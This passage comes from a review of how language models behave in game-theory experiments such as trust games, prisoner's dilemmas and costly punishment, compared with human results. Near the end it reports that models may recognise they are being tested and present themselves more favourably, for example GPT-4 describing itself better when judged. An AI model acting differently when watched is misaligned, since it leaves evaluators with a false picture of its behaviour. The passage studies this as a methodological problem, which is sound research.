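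Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, also appear in Affonso's study. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85 per cent of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's long matches but 28.5 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. For GPT-4o mini the figures were 88 and 50 per cent. Although the rates differed, GPT-4o mini was the more cooperative and the more forgiving of the two in both studies. The known ending, wider range of games and different partners in Affonso's study could all have contributed to the gap.

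Claude 3 Haiku's successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was less forgiving. In Affonso's data, it cooperated after only 5 per cent of defections. That rate includes rounds in which both players had defected, but Claude 3 Haiku had cooperated 40 per cent of the time even after those.

### A single betrayal

A forgiveness rate that combines many games counts cooperating after a partner's first defection the same as cooperating after its ninth in a row, even though the second is probably a mistake rather than forgiveness. A model that retaliates can also provoke more defections from its partner, which are then included in the model's own score. Researchers avoid both problems by making the partner defect once, at a moment the researchers choose.

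Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the rest, as the grim trigger strategy would after a single defection. It was not simply exploiting a cooperative partner, because it never defected against a program that cooperated from the start, although defecting would have earned it more.

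Holding the grudge also raised GPT-4's score. In this game, mutual cooperation gives each player 8 points and a lone defector gets 10, so GPT-4 earned 90 points over the last nine rounds, compared with 72 if it had cooperated. The partner could not punish it for defecting. A test in which the partner retaliated would show whether GPT-4 kept defecting when doing so lowered its score.

GPT-4 remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the order of the options and the cover story, but its play did change with what they told it about the other player. When they said that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again, as people do when told this. When they said that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round and earned more by doing so.

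GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round or when the chance of another round varied. Akata and colleagues suggest that it may have been unable to reason backward. Affonso saw the same pattern in some Claude models and leaned towards attributing it to goodwill, but the pattern also occurred in GPT-4, which was far from forgiving.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), the betrayal came later, after the players had learned to cooperate. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro acted as competing producers. Each chose a quantity to produce and, for each unit, earned 15 minus the total the two produced. Selfish players would each produce 5 and earn 25, but if both cut production to 3.75, each would earn about 28. Both agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by round 5.

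In round 6 the experimenters raised one producer's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75, and the other agent responded by producing 5. In round 7 they cut the same producer's quantity to 2.5 as a kind of apology, and the other agent went back to 3.75. Cooperation broke down towards the end of the game, and in the last round an agent chose the most profitable selfish reply. This agrees with what Affonso found for Google's larger models.

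The quick reconciliation differs from GPT-4's lasting retaliation, but the two partners also behaved differently. Akata and colleagues' program simply resumed cooperating, whereas the producer cut its quantity to 2.5. This gave up about 6 points of profit compared with returning to 3.75, which made its attempt to reconcile more convincing.

Yao and colleagues interpret the agent's move to 5 as punishment. It could equally have been self-protection, because 5 is the quantity that selfish players would choose and earns only about 0.1 less than the best possible reply. The agent may also have been following instructions. In the cooperative prompt they print for a related bidding game, Yao and colleagues instruct the agent to match a partner who cooperates and punish one who exploits it. They illustrate the betrayal with a single run, so the example is best read as a demonstration of the method.

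### Forgiveness and memory

A long record of past rounds can confuse an agent. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested three older models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. It first checked that the models understood the game by asking them about the payoffs, past moves and running totals. The models answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

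Against a partner that always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the full history, it drifted back towards cooperation and was cooperating every time after round 50. The more likely explanation is that Llama 2 could not make sense of a long history, but measuring only its forgiveness rate would have made it look very generous. The problem would not have appeared in a ten-round game.

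In their main experiment, Fontana and colleagues used partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time with any partner that ever defected, but almost always with one that never did. GPT-4 behaved similarly in the study by Akata and colleagues. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became much more tolerant once the partner cooperated in more than about 60 to 70 per cent of rounds. Since these partners chose at random, forgiving them could not make them cooperate more. Defecting always earned more, so Llama 3's harshness was a good strategy against them.

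Fontana and colleagues also define forgiveness differently from Affonso. Their measure lowers a model's score each time it keeps defecting after its partner has returned to cooperation. This is closer to the everyday meaning of forgiveness and can be used to distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat. The same play can therefore count as forgiving in one study and unforgiving in the other.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) tests the effect of memory by showing agents between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds. Its subtitle states the conclusion that "expanded recall erodes cooperative intent", the opposite of what happened with Llama 2. One of its four games is called "Trust Game", but, as in Yue and colleagues' test of the same name, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

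## Trust games in which a player can pay for revenge

A player who stops cooperating after a betrayal may want to hurt the partner or just avoid another loss. Defecting is the best reply to a partner who is likely to defect again, and a sender who stops trusting a dishonest receiver keeps $10 a round. GPT-4 scored higher because it kept defecting after its partner defected once. Withdrawing cooperation is weak evidence that a model is vengeful, because a player who cares only about money would often do the same.

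Economists get better evidence by adding a final stage to the trust game, in which the sender can pay to reduce the receiver's money, a form of costly punishment.

### What the extra stage adds

Suppose a sender starts with $10 and sends $6. The receiver, who starts with nothing, gets $18 and returns none of it. The sender has $4 left. In the final stage, each dollar the sender spends removes $3 from the receiver. A sender who spends $2 finishes with $2 and leaves the receiver with $12.

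More generally, if the sender spends p and each dollar removes k dollars, the players finish with:

- sender: E − s + r − p
- receiver: 3s − r − kp

Every dollar of p costs the sender a dollar, whatever happened earlier, so a selfish sender spends nothing on punishment. A receiver who knows the sender is selfish expects no punishment and still returns nothing. Backward induction therefore predicts no transfers, as in the ordinary game, and no punishment.

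The extra stage can change the outcome if the receiver believes that the sender is vengeful. If the receiver keeps everything and the sender spends the whole $4 on punishment, the receiver finishes with $6. Returning $6 leaves the receiver with $12, if that is enough to satisfy the sender. The threat of punishment can deter the receiver only before the receiver decides how much to return. Once the receiver has kept the money, punishing earns the sender nothing if the two will never meet again.

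A sender who pays anyway may want revenge, may have learned a norm that cheats should be punished, or may dislike having less than the receiver. Spending p narrows the gap between them by (k − 1)p, or $4 in the example. Researchers can rule out this last motive by setting k to 1, so that punishment leaves the gap unchanged.

Revenge also requires the punisher to be the victim. Economists use the term "third-party punishment" when an observer who has lost nothing pays to punish a player. This is better evidence that the observer is enforcing a norm than that they hold a grudge.

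### How people punish a betrayal

In *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (2004), de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues ran a trust game of this kind with 15 men as senders. Both players started with 10 money units. The sender could keep his 10 or send them all, and the experimenter quadrupled the transfer to 40. The receiver, now holding 50, could return 25 or keep everything and leave the sender with nothing.

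The sender then had a minute to assign up to 20 punishment points. In the standard condition each point cost the sender 1 unit and the receiver 2, so full punishment cost them 20 and 40. Each sender met seven different partners, four of whom kept everything. Fourteen of the men trusted all seven, and the results cover those 14:

| Who decided to keep the money | Cost of a point to the sender | Loss to the receiver | Senders who punished |
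|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver | 1 | 2 | 12 of 14 |
| The receiver | 0 | 2 | 14 of 14 |
| A random device | 1 | 2 | 3 of 14 |

In a fourth condition the points were only symbolic and removed no money.

The comparison with the random device is the most useful part of the design. The sender lost just as much and ended up just as far behind, yet few senders punished, and those few spent little. Most of the punishment must therefore have been a response to the receiver's decision. (People will punish a machine for its own choices, though: Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, reports experiments in which more than 6,000 people paid to punish unfair algorithms about as often as unfair humans.)

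De Quervain and colleagues also scanned the senders' brains. The caudate nucleus, a region involved in processing rewards, was more active when senders could really hurt a receiver who had cheated them. Among men who punished as much as possible when it was free, those with more activity there spent more when it was costly. The researchers conclude that people expect satisfaction from punishing. The sample was small and entirely male, but the scans are some evidence about motive. There is no such evidence when a language model pays to punish, and the model may simply have learned from its training text that people punish cheats.

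A much larger study found far less revenge. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six short games. In most of them, the participant started with 70p, and another player could steal 20p or do nothing. The participant could then pay 10p to remove 30p from the other player. In one game a computer carried out the theft, in another the thief stole from somebody else, and in a third punishment cost as much as it removed. Each motive for punishing predicts a different pattern over the 12 decisions.

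The most common pattern was never to punish, and 43 per cent of people followed it. About 6 per cent punished only when the theft had left them with less than the thief, and 7 per cent only when punishing made everyone's money more equal. Eleven people fitted the revenge pattern exactly.

That last figure depends on an odd definition. Claessens and colleagues define avengers as people who punish anyone who gained at their expense, even if the computer made the choice. Someone who punished only deliberate theft, as most of de Quervain's senders did, would count as a deterrer. But only 15 people fitted the deterrer pattern, so avengers and deterrers together make up little more than 1 per cent of the sample. About 41 per cent fitted no pattern exactly, and revenge may have been one of several motives for some of them.

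Payoff gaps may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In four of the five games where the participant was the victim, the theft left the participant level with the thief or ahead. De Quervain's senders had trusted someone and ended up 50 units behind that person. Most people may pay for revenge only when the wrong is deliberate and the gap is large.

### Threatening the receiver in advance

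Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, studied the threat of a fine. Both players started with 10 units, and the experimenter tripled the transfer as usual. The sender also stated how much they wanted back. In one version, the sender could commit in advance to fining the receiver 4 units for returning less than that amount. The fine cost the sender nothing, and the receiver knew about it before deciding how much to return.

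A selfish receiver would return up to 4 units to avoid the fine and nothing without it, so the threat ought to have helped. The results went the other way:

| | No fine available | Sender threatened a fine | Sender chose not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Average amount sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Share of the tripled money returned | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Sender's final holding | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

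Senders who threatened a fine finished with less than the 10 units they could have kept by sending nothing. The difference in return share between senders who threatened and those who chose not to just missed the usual level of significance (p = 0.054). The senders had also decided for themselves whether to threaten, and they differed in how much they sent. After adjusting for the transfer and the amount demanded, Fehr and Rockenbach still found that a threat lowered the return by about 4.6 units.

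Threats of a fine seem to have reduced returns mainly when senders were greedy. Returning two thirds of the tripled money would leave both players with the same amount. When senders demanded more than that, receivers returned 22 per cent if threatened with a fine and 60 per cent if not. For more modest demands the figures were 35 and 43 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

Fehr and Rockenbach then showed 50 new senders how receivers had responded in the first experiment. Thirty-four of these senders still threatened the fine. Fehr and Rockenbach infer that they wanted to punish cheats even if it meant earning less. That is plausible, although some may have thought their own receiver would respond differently.

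If a language model played the sender in this version, it might make a threat because it wrongly expected the threat to raise returns. The threat would be hard to interpret as vengeance unless the researcher had first shown the model that threats tend to backfire, as Fehr and Rockenbach found.

### A game with taking as well as giving

In the ordinary trust game, the worst a sender can do to a receiver is to send nothing. *The Moonlighting Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 2000) lets the first player take money as well as give it. The second player can then return money or pay to punish the first player, so one experiment can measure how people respond to both kindness and harm.

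In the version that EconPort describes, the first player can pass up to $10 to the second player, which the experimenter triples, or take up to $5 from the second player, which the experimenter does not multiply. The second player can then give money back, at a cost of $1 for each dollar the first player receives, or pay 33 cents for each dollar removed from the first player.

Suppose both players start with $10 and the first takes $5 from the second, leaving them with $15 and $5. The second player can then spend about $2 to remove $6 from the first, which leaves the first with $9 and the second with about $3. The first player now has less than if they had taken nothing, but the second has also lost a further $2 or so by retaliating.

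Abbink and colleagues found that "retribution is much more compelling than reciprocity", meaning that people punished harm more reliably than they repaid kindness. They also let some pairs make unenforceable agreements beforehand. These agreements increased trust, but they found no evidence that the agreements increased repayment.

The finding suggests that one kind of response can't be reliably inferred from the other. An agent that returns little when a sender trusts it might still pay to punish a player who robs it, and the ordinary trust game would not reveal this. The moonlighting game also has a weakness. A victim of theft usually has less money than the thief, so punishment could reflect either revenge or a dislike of being behind. Separating the two requires a control like de Quervain and colleagues' random device.

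### Language models that have been wronged

Researchers have rarely, if ever, given language models the full game, in which the model sends money, loses it to a dishonest receiver and can then pay to punish the receiver. Existing studies each cover part of this game.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, come closest to giving a model a chance to take revenge. In one of their games, the model and another agent each get $25 from a pool they are supposed to share equally, and the other agent takes an extra $15. The model can pay $5 to make the other agent lose $15.

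If the model pays, its holdings fall from $25 to $20 and the other agent's fall from $40 to $25. The other agent loses exactly what it took, and the gap between them narrows from $15 to $5. A model might therefore pay to restore a fair outcome, with no particular wish to hurt the other agent. The model also has a weaker grievance than a betrayed sender, because the extra money came from the pool and not from the model's own $25.

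Sun and Zhang tested whether they could make Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, more forgiving by changing its activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They had it answer questions under instructions to be forgiving and under instructions to be unforgiving, and measured the average difference in its activations. They then added multiples of this difference to the activations while the model played. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, rated how forgiving the answers were.

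Pushing the model harder towards forgiveness made its answers sound more forgiving, but it also became more inclined to pay for punishment and, in trust games, sent less to a partner who had previously kept everything. At strong settings, it talked about rebuilding confidence cautiously, with transfers of around $30 out of $100. At the normal setting, it was more likely to sympathise with the partner and mention the possible gains from investing.

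The same method had worked much better for altruism, raising the average gift in a dictator game from $15 to as much as $55. Its failure with forgiveness is therefore informative, though it comes from one small model. A researcher who scored only the model's language would have concluded that it had become more forgiving.

Sun and Zhang also varied whether the partner had apologised in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the punishment game. Their results therefore don't show whether an apology would make a model less willing to pay for revenge.

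*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* looked for revenge among models that could punish one another repeatedly. The models played a ten-round public goods game in groups of four, and each player received 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed to the pot returned 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 but the group as a whole gained. After seeing the contributions, each player could spend tokens on punishment, and each token spent removed three from the target. The players were Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

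If models took revenge, those punished more in one round should have punished others more in the next. The correlation between the two was close to zero at every size, ranging from −0.13 to +0.12.

This may reflect missing information in the prompts rather than a lack of vengefulness in the models. The printed punishment prompts include each player's contribution in the current round and a statement that targets will not know who punished them, but no record of any punishment the model itself has received. Without knowing that it was punished and by whom, a model cannot deliberately retaliate against the right player. Unreadable answers were also counted as zero punishment, which could weaken any correlation that did exist.

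The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave more punishment to players who contributed more. Some people also punish generous contributors, and one explanation is that free riders are retaliating against those who punished them. Retaliation cannot fully explain the models' behaviour, because two of these three models showed the pattern in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The largest model instead mostly punished low contributors.

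Punishment did not help the groups either, lowering the models' final-round contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. In the human experiments used for comparison, it raised them by about 12 tokens. Calling it a "fee", a "deduction" or "points" instead of "punishment" made no consistent difference. It seems unlikely that the models were punishing for revenge, deterrence or any other clear purpose.

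### Language models as bystanders

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of punishment by models and people, studies punishment by third parties. In its game, one player divides 30 points with another while an observer watches. The observer has 10 points and can pay to reduce the divider's earnings to zero, at a price that varies by trial from 0 to 9 points. The game is anonymous and the players do not meet again, so the observer gains nothing by paying.

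Liu and colleagues compared 1,017 people with the same number of agents on each of four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Agents on all four models punished more than people did. On three of the models, the agents' odds of punishing were between 12 and 45 times the human odds. If people punished half the time, for example, agents with 12 times the odds would punish 92 per cent of the time.

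People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price rose. The models behaved almost as if they were applying a rule. They rarely punished an equal split, but their punishment rate jumped as soon as the divider kept 16 points and gave 14, and it hardly rose after that. Most were less sensitive to the price than people were, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher. The two models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to the price than the other two.

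Before deciding, each person and each model rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings about the division were. When Liu and colleagues reran the experiment without this question, punishment fell. The question had a larger effect on three of the models than on people, and about the same effect on o3-mini as on people.

Liu and colleagues describe this as the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models. The experiment shows that the rating question affects the choice. But a negative rating, like GPT-4's warm words about humanity before a large transfer, may lead to a matching choice whether or not anything like an emotion is involved. A maths question that used the same kind of grid controls for the act of giving two numbers, but not for the effect of describing the division as unpleasant.

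The question also complicates the main comparison, because everyone in it had to answer. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that the question's extra effect on GPT-3.5 was larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and people, so without the question that model might not have been more punitive than people. The gaps for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 would still be large.

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, asked whether agents that punish are also more trustworthy. They used GPT-4o agents to simulate an earlier experiment on humans. In the first stage, an agent watched a sender keep all $10 and could pay $2 to take $6 from that sender. In the second, that agent was the receiver in a new trust game, with a partner who knew whether it had punished the sender.

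Every agent punished when it had no persona. Among agents with personas, 65 per cent punished when their future partner would find out and 49 per cent when the decision stayed private. Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference to concern for reputation and the remaining 49 per cent to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness. The difference does show that the agents responded to being observed. The private punishment is harder to interpret, because an agent could be imitating what its persona would do, and the sender it punished had only declined to trust somebody.

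Partners sent more to agents that had punished, and those agents returned more:

| | Simulated agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 50% | 62% |
| Sent to non-punishers | 41% | 45% |
| Returned by punishers | 55% | 45% |
| Returned by non-punishers | 45% | 37% |

The direction matches the human results in both cases, but the prompts helped produce it. When Cross and colleagues removed an instruction to think about what kind of person the partner was, agents sent almost the same amount to punishers and non-punishers. Punishers still returned more, but before each decision the program had the agent describe its approach to fairness based on its persona and past actions. An agent that had just paid to punish selfishness would probably describe itself as fair and then return money accordingly.

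### Apology and compensation

After a betrayal, the player who gained can also try to repair the damage. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested this with four recent models in a prisoner's dilemma with no punishment stage. They told two copies of the same model how the previous round had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, showed the messages to both, and then asked each for its next move.

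The payoffs were penalties. When one agent defected and the other cooperated, the defector's penalty was 0 and the victim's was 10. In the second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty. An offer of 5 would leave them equal. All the defectors apologised, but they differed in how often they offered compensation and in what happened next:

| Model | Defectors that offered compensation | Average offer | Victims that cooperated after an offer |
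|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 6 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

Compensation may have persuaded the GPT-5.5 and Gemini victims to cooperate. In the first experiment, where agents could only apologise, GPT-5.5 victims cooperated about 66 per cent of the time and Gemini victims about 46 per cent. But the agents chose whether to offer compensation, and only one GPT-5.5 defector did not, so that model has almost no cases without compensation for comparison. With Claude, both agents cooperated in 3 of the 14 cases with compensation and 9 of the 16 without it.

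The offers were also a weak test of willingness to pay, because the adjusted penalties appeared in the next prompt but did not count towards any later score. Nine of the 14 Claude agents that offered compensation defected again on the next move, as did 12 of the 30 Mistral agents.

The strangest behaviour came from Mistral agents that had cooperated and suffered the full penalty. In the first experiment, when the prompt gave no earlier history, these victims apologised in all 30 trials, and both agents then defected every time. The victim's defection could have been revenge, but it would also have protected the victim from another penalty of 10. Ufeoshi and colleagues' design cannot separate these motives, because it never lets the victim accept a lower payoff to hurt the defector.

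## How much results change with wording, role and setup

Most of the results so far come from one prompt or a few versions of it. They describe the model only if it would play much the same way if the prompt were worded slightly differently. A test is reliable if it gives about the same result after changes that should make no difference.

Deciding which changes in wording, role or setup should affect an agent's play is partly a matter of judgement. An agent should be equally generous whether it types an amount or picks one from a list, but it might reasonably play differently if its partner were a copy of itself.

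### Answer format and dialogue type

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The games included the dictator game, a public goods game and the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. The models made each decision 100 times by choosing any amount and 100 times by choosing from a list of 21 options. Using the list significantly changed the average decision in 11 of 20 comparisons.

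That count doesn't measure the size of the changes, and when a model gives nearly the same answer 100 times, a tiny shift can be statistically significant. Another of their experiments shows the problem. The models made 25 decisions about dividing points, either between themselves and another player or between two risky accounts, at varying exchange rates. Wang and colleagues scored the answers for consistency, where 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain all 25.

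Llama's score on the sharing decisions fell from 0.968 when the questions came one at a time to 0.756 when all 25 came in one prompt, well below the averages of 0.860 to 0.967 in comparable human studies. The same change lowered Qwen's score on the risk decisions from 0.980 to 0.739. These are large effects, but two of the six statistically significant changes in this experiment were smaller than 0.01, including GPT-4o's rise from 0.994 to 1.000 on the sharing decisions.

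The drop in the small models' scores is another reason to be cautious about the results from the three early chatbots that wrote out 30 one-shot trust games in reply to a single request. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 did not affect any model's consistency.

### Who the model is told to be

Wang and colleagues also gave the models personas, such as a male decision maker or a mathematician. These personas significantly changed the average decision in 100 of 280 comparisons. Occupations changed it more often (48 per cent of comparisons) than traits such as age or gender (26 per cent). The personas had no detectable effect on the scores for how consistent the models' choices were.

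In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) used a prisoner's dilemma in which the players talk before each choice. Four small open models played 20 Portuguese characters, including a trusting psychology student and a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit. Their partner was GPT-4.1 mini, which was given no character. Both players chose to split in about 74 per cent of rounds. Characters written as kind or dutiful cooperated most, while those written as analytical were the most likely to steal from a partner who split.

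The effect depended on the model. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most matches, whereas two Gemma models varied their play much more. Ministral often announced its decision at the end of its message, so its partner could read it before choosing. The evidence from the analytical group is also weak, because the group had only two characters and each combination of character, model and temperature was apparently tested in just one match.

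*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, found a similar divide with far more data. The researchers gave seven models 60 personas in a dictator game and collected about 25,000 answers from each. The persona explained 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 per cent for every other model, including Phi-4. The two studies used different sizes of Gemma 3, so the whole model family may be responsive to personas.

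The persona seems to have affected the other models' explanations more than their offers. A Mistral model playing an accountant called Kathleen offered 45 per cent and cited her professional values as the reason. Gemma 3's offers depended on where the persona appeared as well as what it said. Moving the same description between the system message (the standing instructions) and the user's message changed its average offer by 18.5 percentage points.

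### A partner with the model's own name

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models cooperate more with copies of themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and could put any number of them into a shared pot, which grew by 60 per cent before being divided equally. Each point contributed returned 0.8 to each player.

The prompts described each model's partner either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name. The name was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. Some prompts also told the models to prioritise either their own payoff or the collective welfare.

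Long and Teplica then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. In the second version they also stopped asking for reasons and stopped repeating the rules and the partner's identity every round. The table shows how much the average contribution changed, in points out of 10, when the prompt gave the model's own name:

| Model | Both selfish, first version | Both selfish, second version | Both collective, first version | Both collective, second version |
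|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.98 | +0.15 | −2.25 | −0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.25 | +0.53 | −0.44 | −0.26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.96 | −0.47 | −1.10 | +0.35 |
| Qwen3 | +2.64 | −0.63 | −2.83 | −0.08 |

In the second version, the average effect under selfish instructions went from +2.7 points to −0.1, and for two models it changed direction. Long and Teplica conclude that the effect persisted in a slightly weaker form, and some differences were still statistically significant, but these changes make it hard to call the effect a stable fact about how models treat their copies. Because the second version differed from the first in several ways, the experiment also cannot show which change mattered.

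In a third experiment, four real copies of each model played together. Claude Sonnet 4, told to favour the collective, contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew it was playing copies of itself. With the same instruction in the first experiment, it had contributed slightly less.

### Changing the role and the story

In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, one player offers the other a share of a pot. If the other player rejects the offer, the first keeps everything, so a selfish player should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, and the size of the pot made almost no difference.

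The model's role made a large difference. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45 per cent as the player, but recommended about 1 per cent as the player's adviser. A purchasing agent combines parts of both roles, since it makes the choice itself but spends another person's money.

The grammar of the prompt also affected results. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 16 per cent of the money when the prompt described dividing it "between us", and about 44 per cent when the prompt described Player A and Player B and asked the model to be Player A. The model was less generous when the other player was the person writing the prompt, which is odd because developers train models to please their users.

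Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade, with a discount in place of the gift. A trader can offer a buyer a discount on a holding worth $100,000. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full price, so the best selfish choice is still to offer no discount. Both Llama 4 models offered none. Across several disguises, the models generally became more selfish as the story became more anonymous and technical.

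The two stories use the same arithmetic but describe different social situations. Sharing a windfall is kind, while giving an institutional buyer an unnecessary discount is bad trading. The result shows that the models' generosity depended on the prompt describing the decision as sharing, but it doesn't show that they answered at random. Some results are less sensitive to wording. In experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 still refused to forgive a single defection when the cover story changed.

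Cook and colleagues also changed the models' offers without changing the description of the game. They steered the models' activations much as Sun and Zhang did, using prompts that described a model as a rational optimiser and prompts that described it as fair. This moved the models' offers towards zero or half. Even Gemma 3, which normally offered nothing, moved towards an equal split when the steering was strong enough.

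This steering was based on prompts about currency trading, but it worked in the ordinary dictator game. This suggests that the models process the two versions partly in the same way, even though they make different offers in each. It also shows that a model's usual offer can be changed without retraining. Steering isn't a source of error in ordinary tests, because nobody would steer a model this way by accident.

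### Two opposite results for GPT-5 Mini

The same model can also look very different in two studies. GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3 per cent of the time in Affonso's games, and Affonso classifies it as an unconditional defector. In Yue and colleagues' tournament, it had the second-highest payoff of the six models, at 1.836 points a round.

The agent is very unlikely to have averaged 1.836 points by defecting. A lone defector gets 3 points, so a player that always defected would reach that average only if its partners cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds despite being exploited. The first version of Yue and colleagues' paper gives a cooperation rate of 97 per cent and a betrayal rate of 0 per cent.

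The models' ranking changed too. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated far more than GPT-5 Mini in Affonso's games (57 per cent against 6 per cent) but less in the tournament (82 per cent against 97 per cent).

The mix of games in Affonso's figure cannot explain the gap. The figure covers ten games, only four of them prisoner's dilemmas. If all ten counted equally and GPT-5 Mini never cooperated in the other six, its cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemmas would be only about 16 per cent. The maximum is probably lower, because the prisoner's dilemmas had more fixed opponents and so more weight in the average.

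Nor can less cooperative partners explain it. In Affonso's data, GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 10.5 per cent of the time even when its partner had just cooperated. That leaves several differences in design:

| | Affonso | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| End of the game | Known, usually after ten rounds | Random, with a stated chance of another round |
| Names of the moves | Neutral letters | COOPERATE and DEFECT |
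| Description | A game with another player | A repeated trust game |
| Instruction to maximise payoff | No | Yes |
| Gain from defecting against a cooperator | 2 points in the standard version | 1 point |
| Answer | Move with visible reasoning | Move only |

The most likely explanation is that players knew which round was last in Affonso's games but not in the tournament, which changes what a selfish player should do. A competent selfish player could have defected throughout Affonso's games and cooperated in the tournament, so GPT-5 Mini's play may be consistent.

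The names of the moves are a plausible alternative explanation, since Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that neutral names made larger models cooperate less. Calling the game a trust game may have had a similar effect. The tournament can't distinguish these explanations because the chance of another round was always high enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

The obvious experiment is to change only the statement about the number of rounds in Affonso's prompt, then restore it and change only the names. Affonso registered tests with other cover stories, goals and personalities but did not run them at scale. For now, "unconditional defector" is too strong a label for a model that cooperated in 97 per cent of rounds elsewhere.

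### Recognising the game or the test

A model that recognises a famous game may repeat what it has read about the game, whether that is the prediction that players will act selfishly or the results of human experiments. Cook and colleagues compare such a model to an economics student answering a question rather than an agent responding to incentives.

The reasons the models gave for their offers are good evidence of recognition, because both models were playing a dictator game but seem to have recalled the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Phi-4 offered 40 per cent and explained that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent, but a rejection in this dictator game would have given Phi-4 the whole pot. Gemma 3 offered nothing or nearly nothing, and explained that the other player would rather accept something than get nothing, which is the textbook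 argument for a low offer in the ultimatum game. These explanations may not be what caused the offers, but neither fits the game the models were playing.

Disguising a game may keep models from relying on published research about it. When Cook and colleagues presented the dictator game as a currency trade, the models' written reasoning relied less on the research literature, and their offers were lower. But the disguise also removed the idea of sharing, so either change could explain the lower offers. Cook and colleagues did not try to separate the two.

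A better test of whether a model recognises the game would keep the familiar story but change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. The experimenter could halve the transfer instead of tripling it, so that a sender who passed on $10 would get back $5 at most. A model that still sent half its money and wrote about mutual gains would be repeating text from its training data.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, even if it doesn't recognise the game. Cook and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, in which GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing and emotionally stable when the context implied that somebody would judge its answers. If models also try to make a good impression in games, they will look fairer in tests than in ordinary use. The study used personality questionnaires and an old model, so it is only indirect evidence about how current models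 play.

Long and Teplica found a related problem by accident. Their first experiment repeated the rules before every round, and Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally treated the repetition as a deliberate signal. In one game it counted seven reminders and noted "increasing emphasis on the competitive framing", although the researchers had only meant to restate the setup. Such remarks appeared in 41 of 18,000 rounds, but the effect could be larger, since a model may not write down everything that affects its choice. Partly for this reason, they dropped the reminders from their second experiment.

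To measure the effect of test awareness, researchers would have to put the same choice into an ordinary work task, with no mention of a game, and compare the results. They would also have to keep the stakes and the other party the same, or they would be changing the social situation again.

### Whether models play like people

Recognition also makes it harder to judge whether models imitate people well. Polachek and colleagues (2025) found that models imitate people poorly, but a November 2025 paper cited by Affonso reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce overall patterns of human cooperation across classic games.

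Both findings could be right, because a model can match people by one standard and fail by another. Wang and colleagues, for example, repeatedly drew one decision by a model and one by a person, and compared how likely each was to have come from the human data. A model passed if its decision was at least as likely as the person's in more than half of the comparisons. GPT-4o passed in every game.

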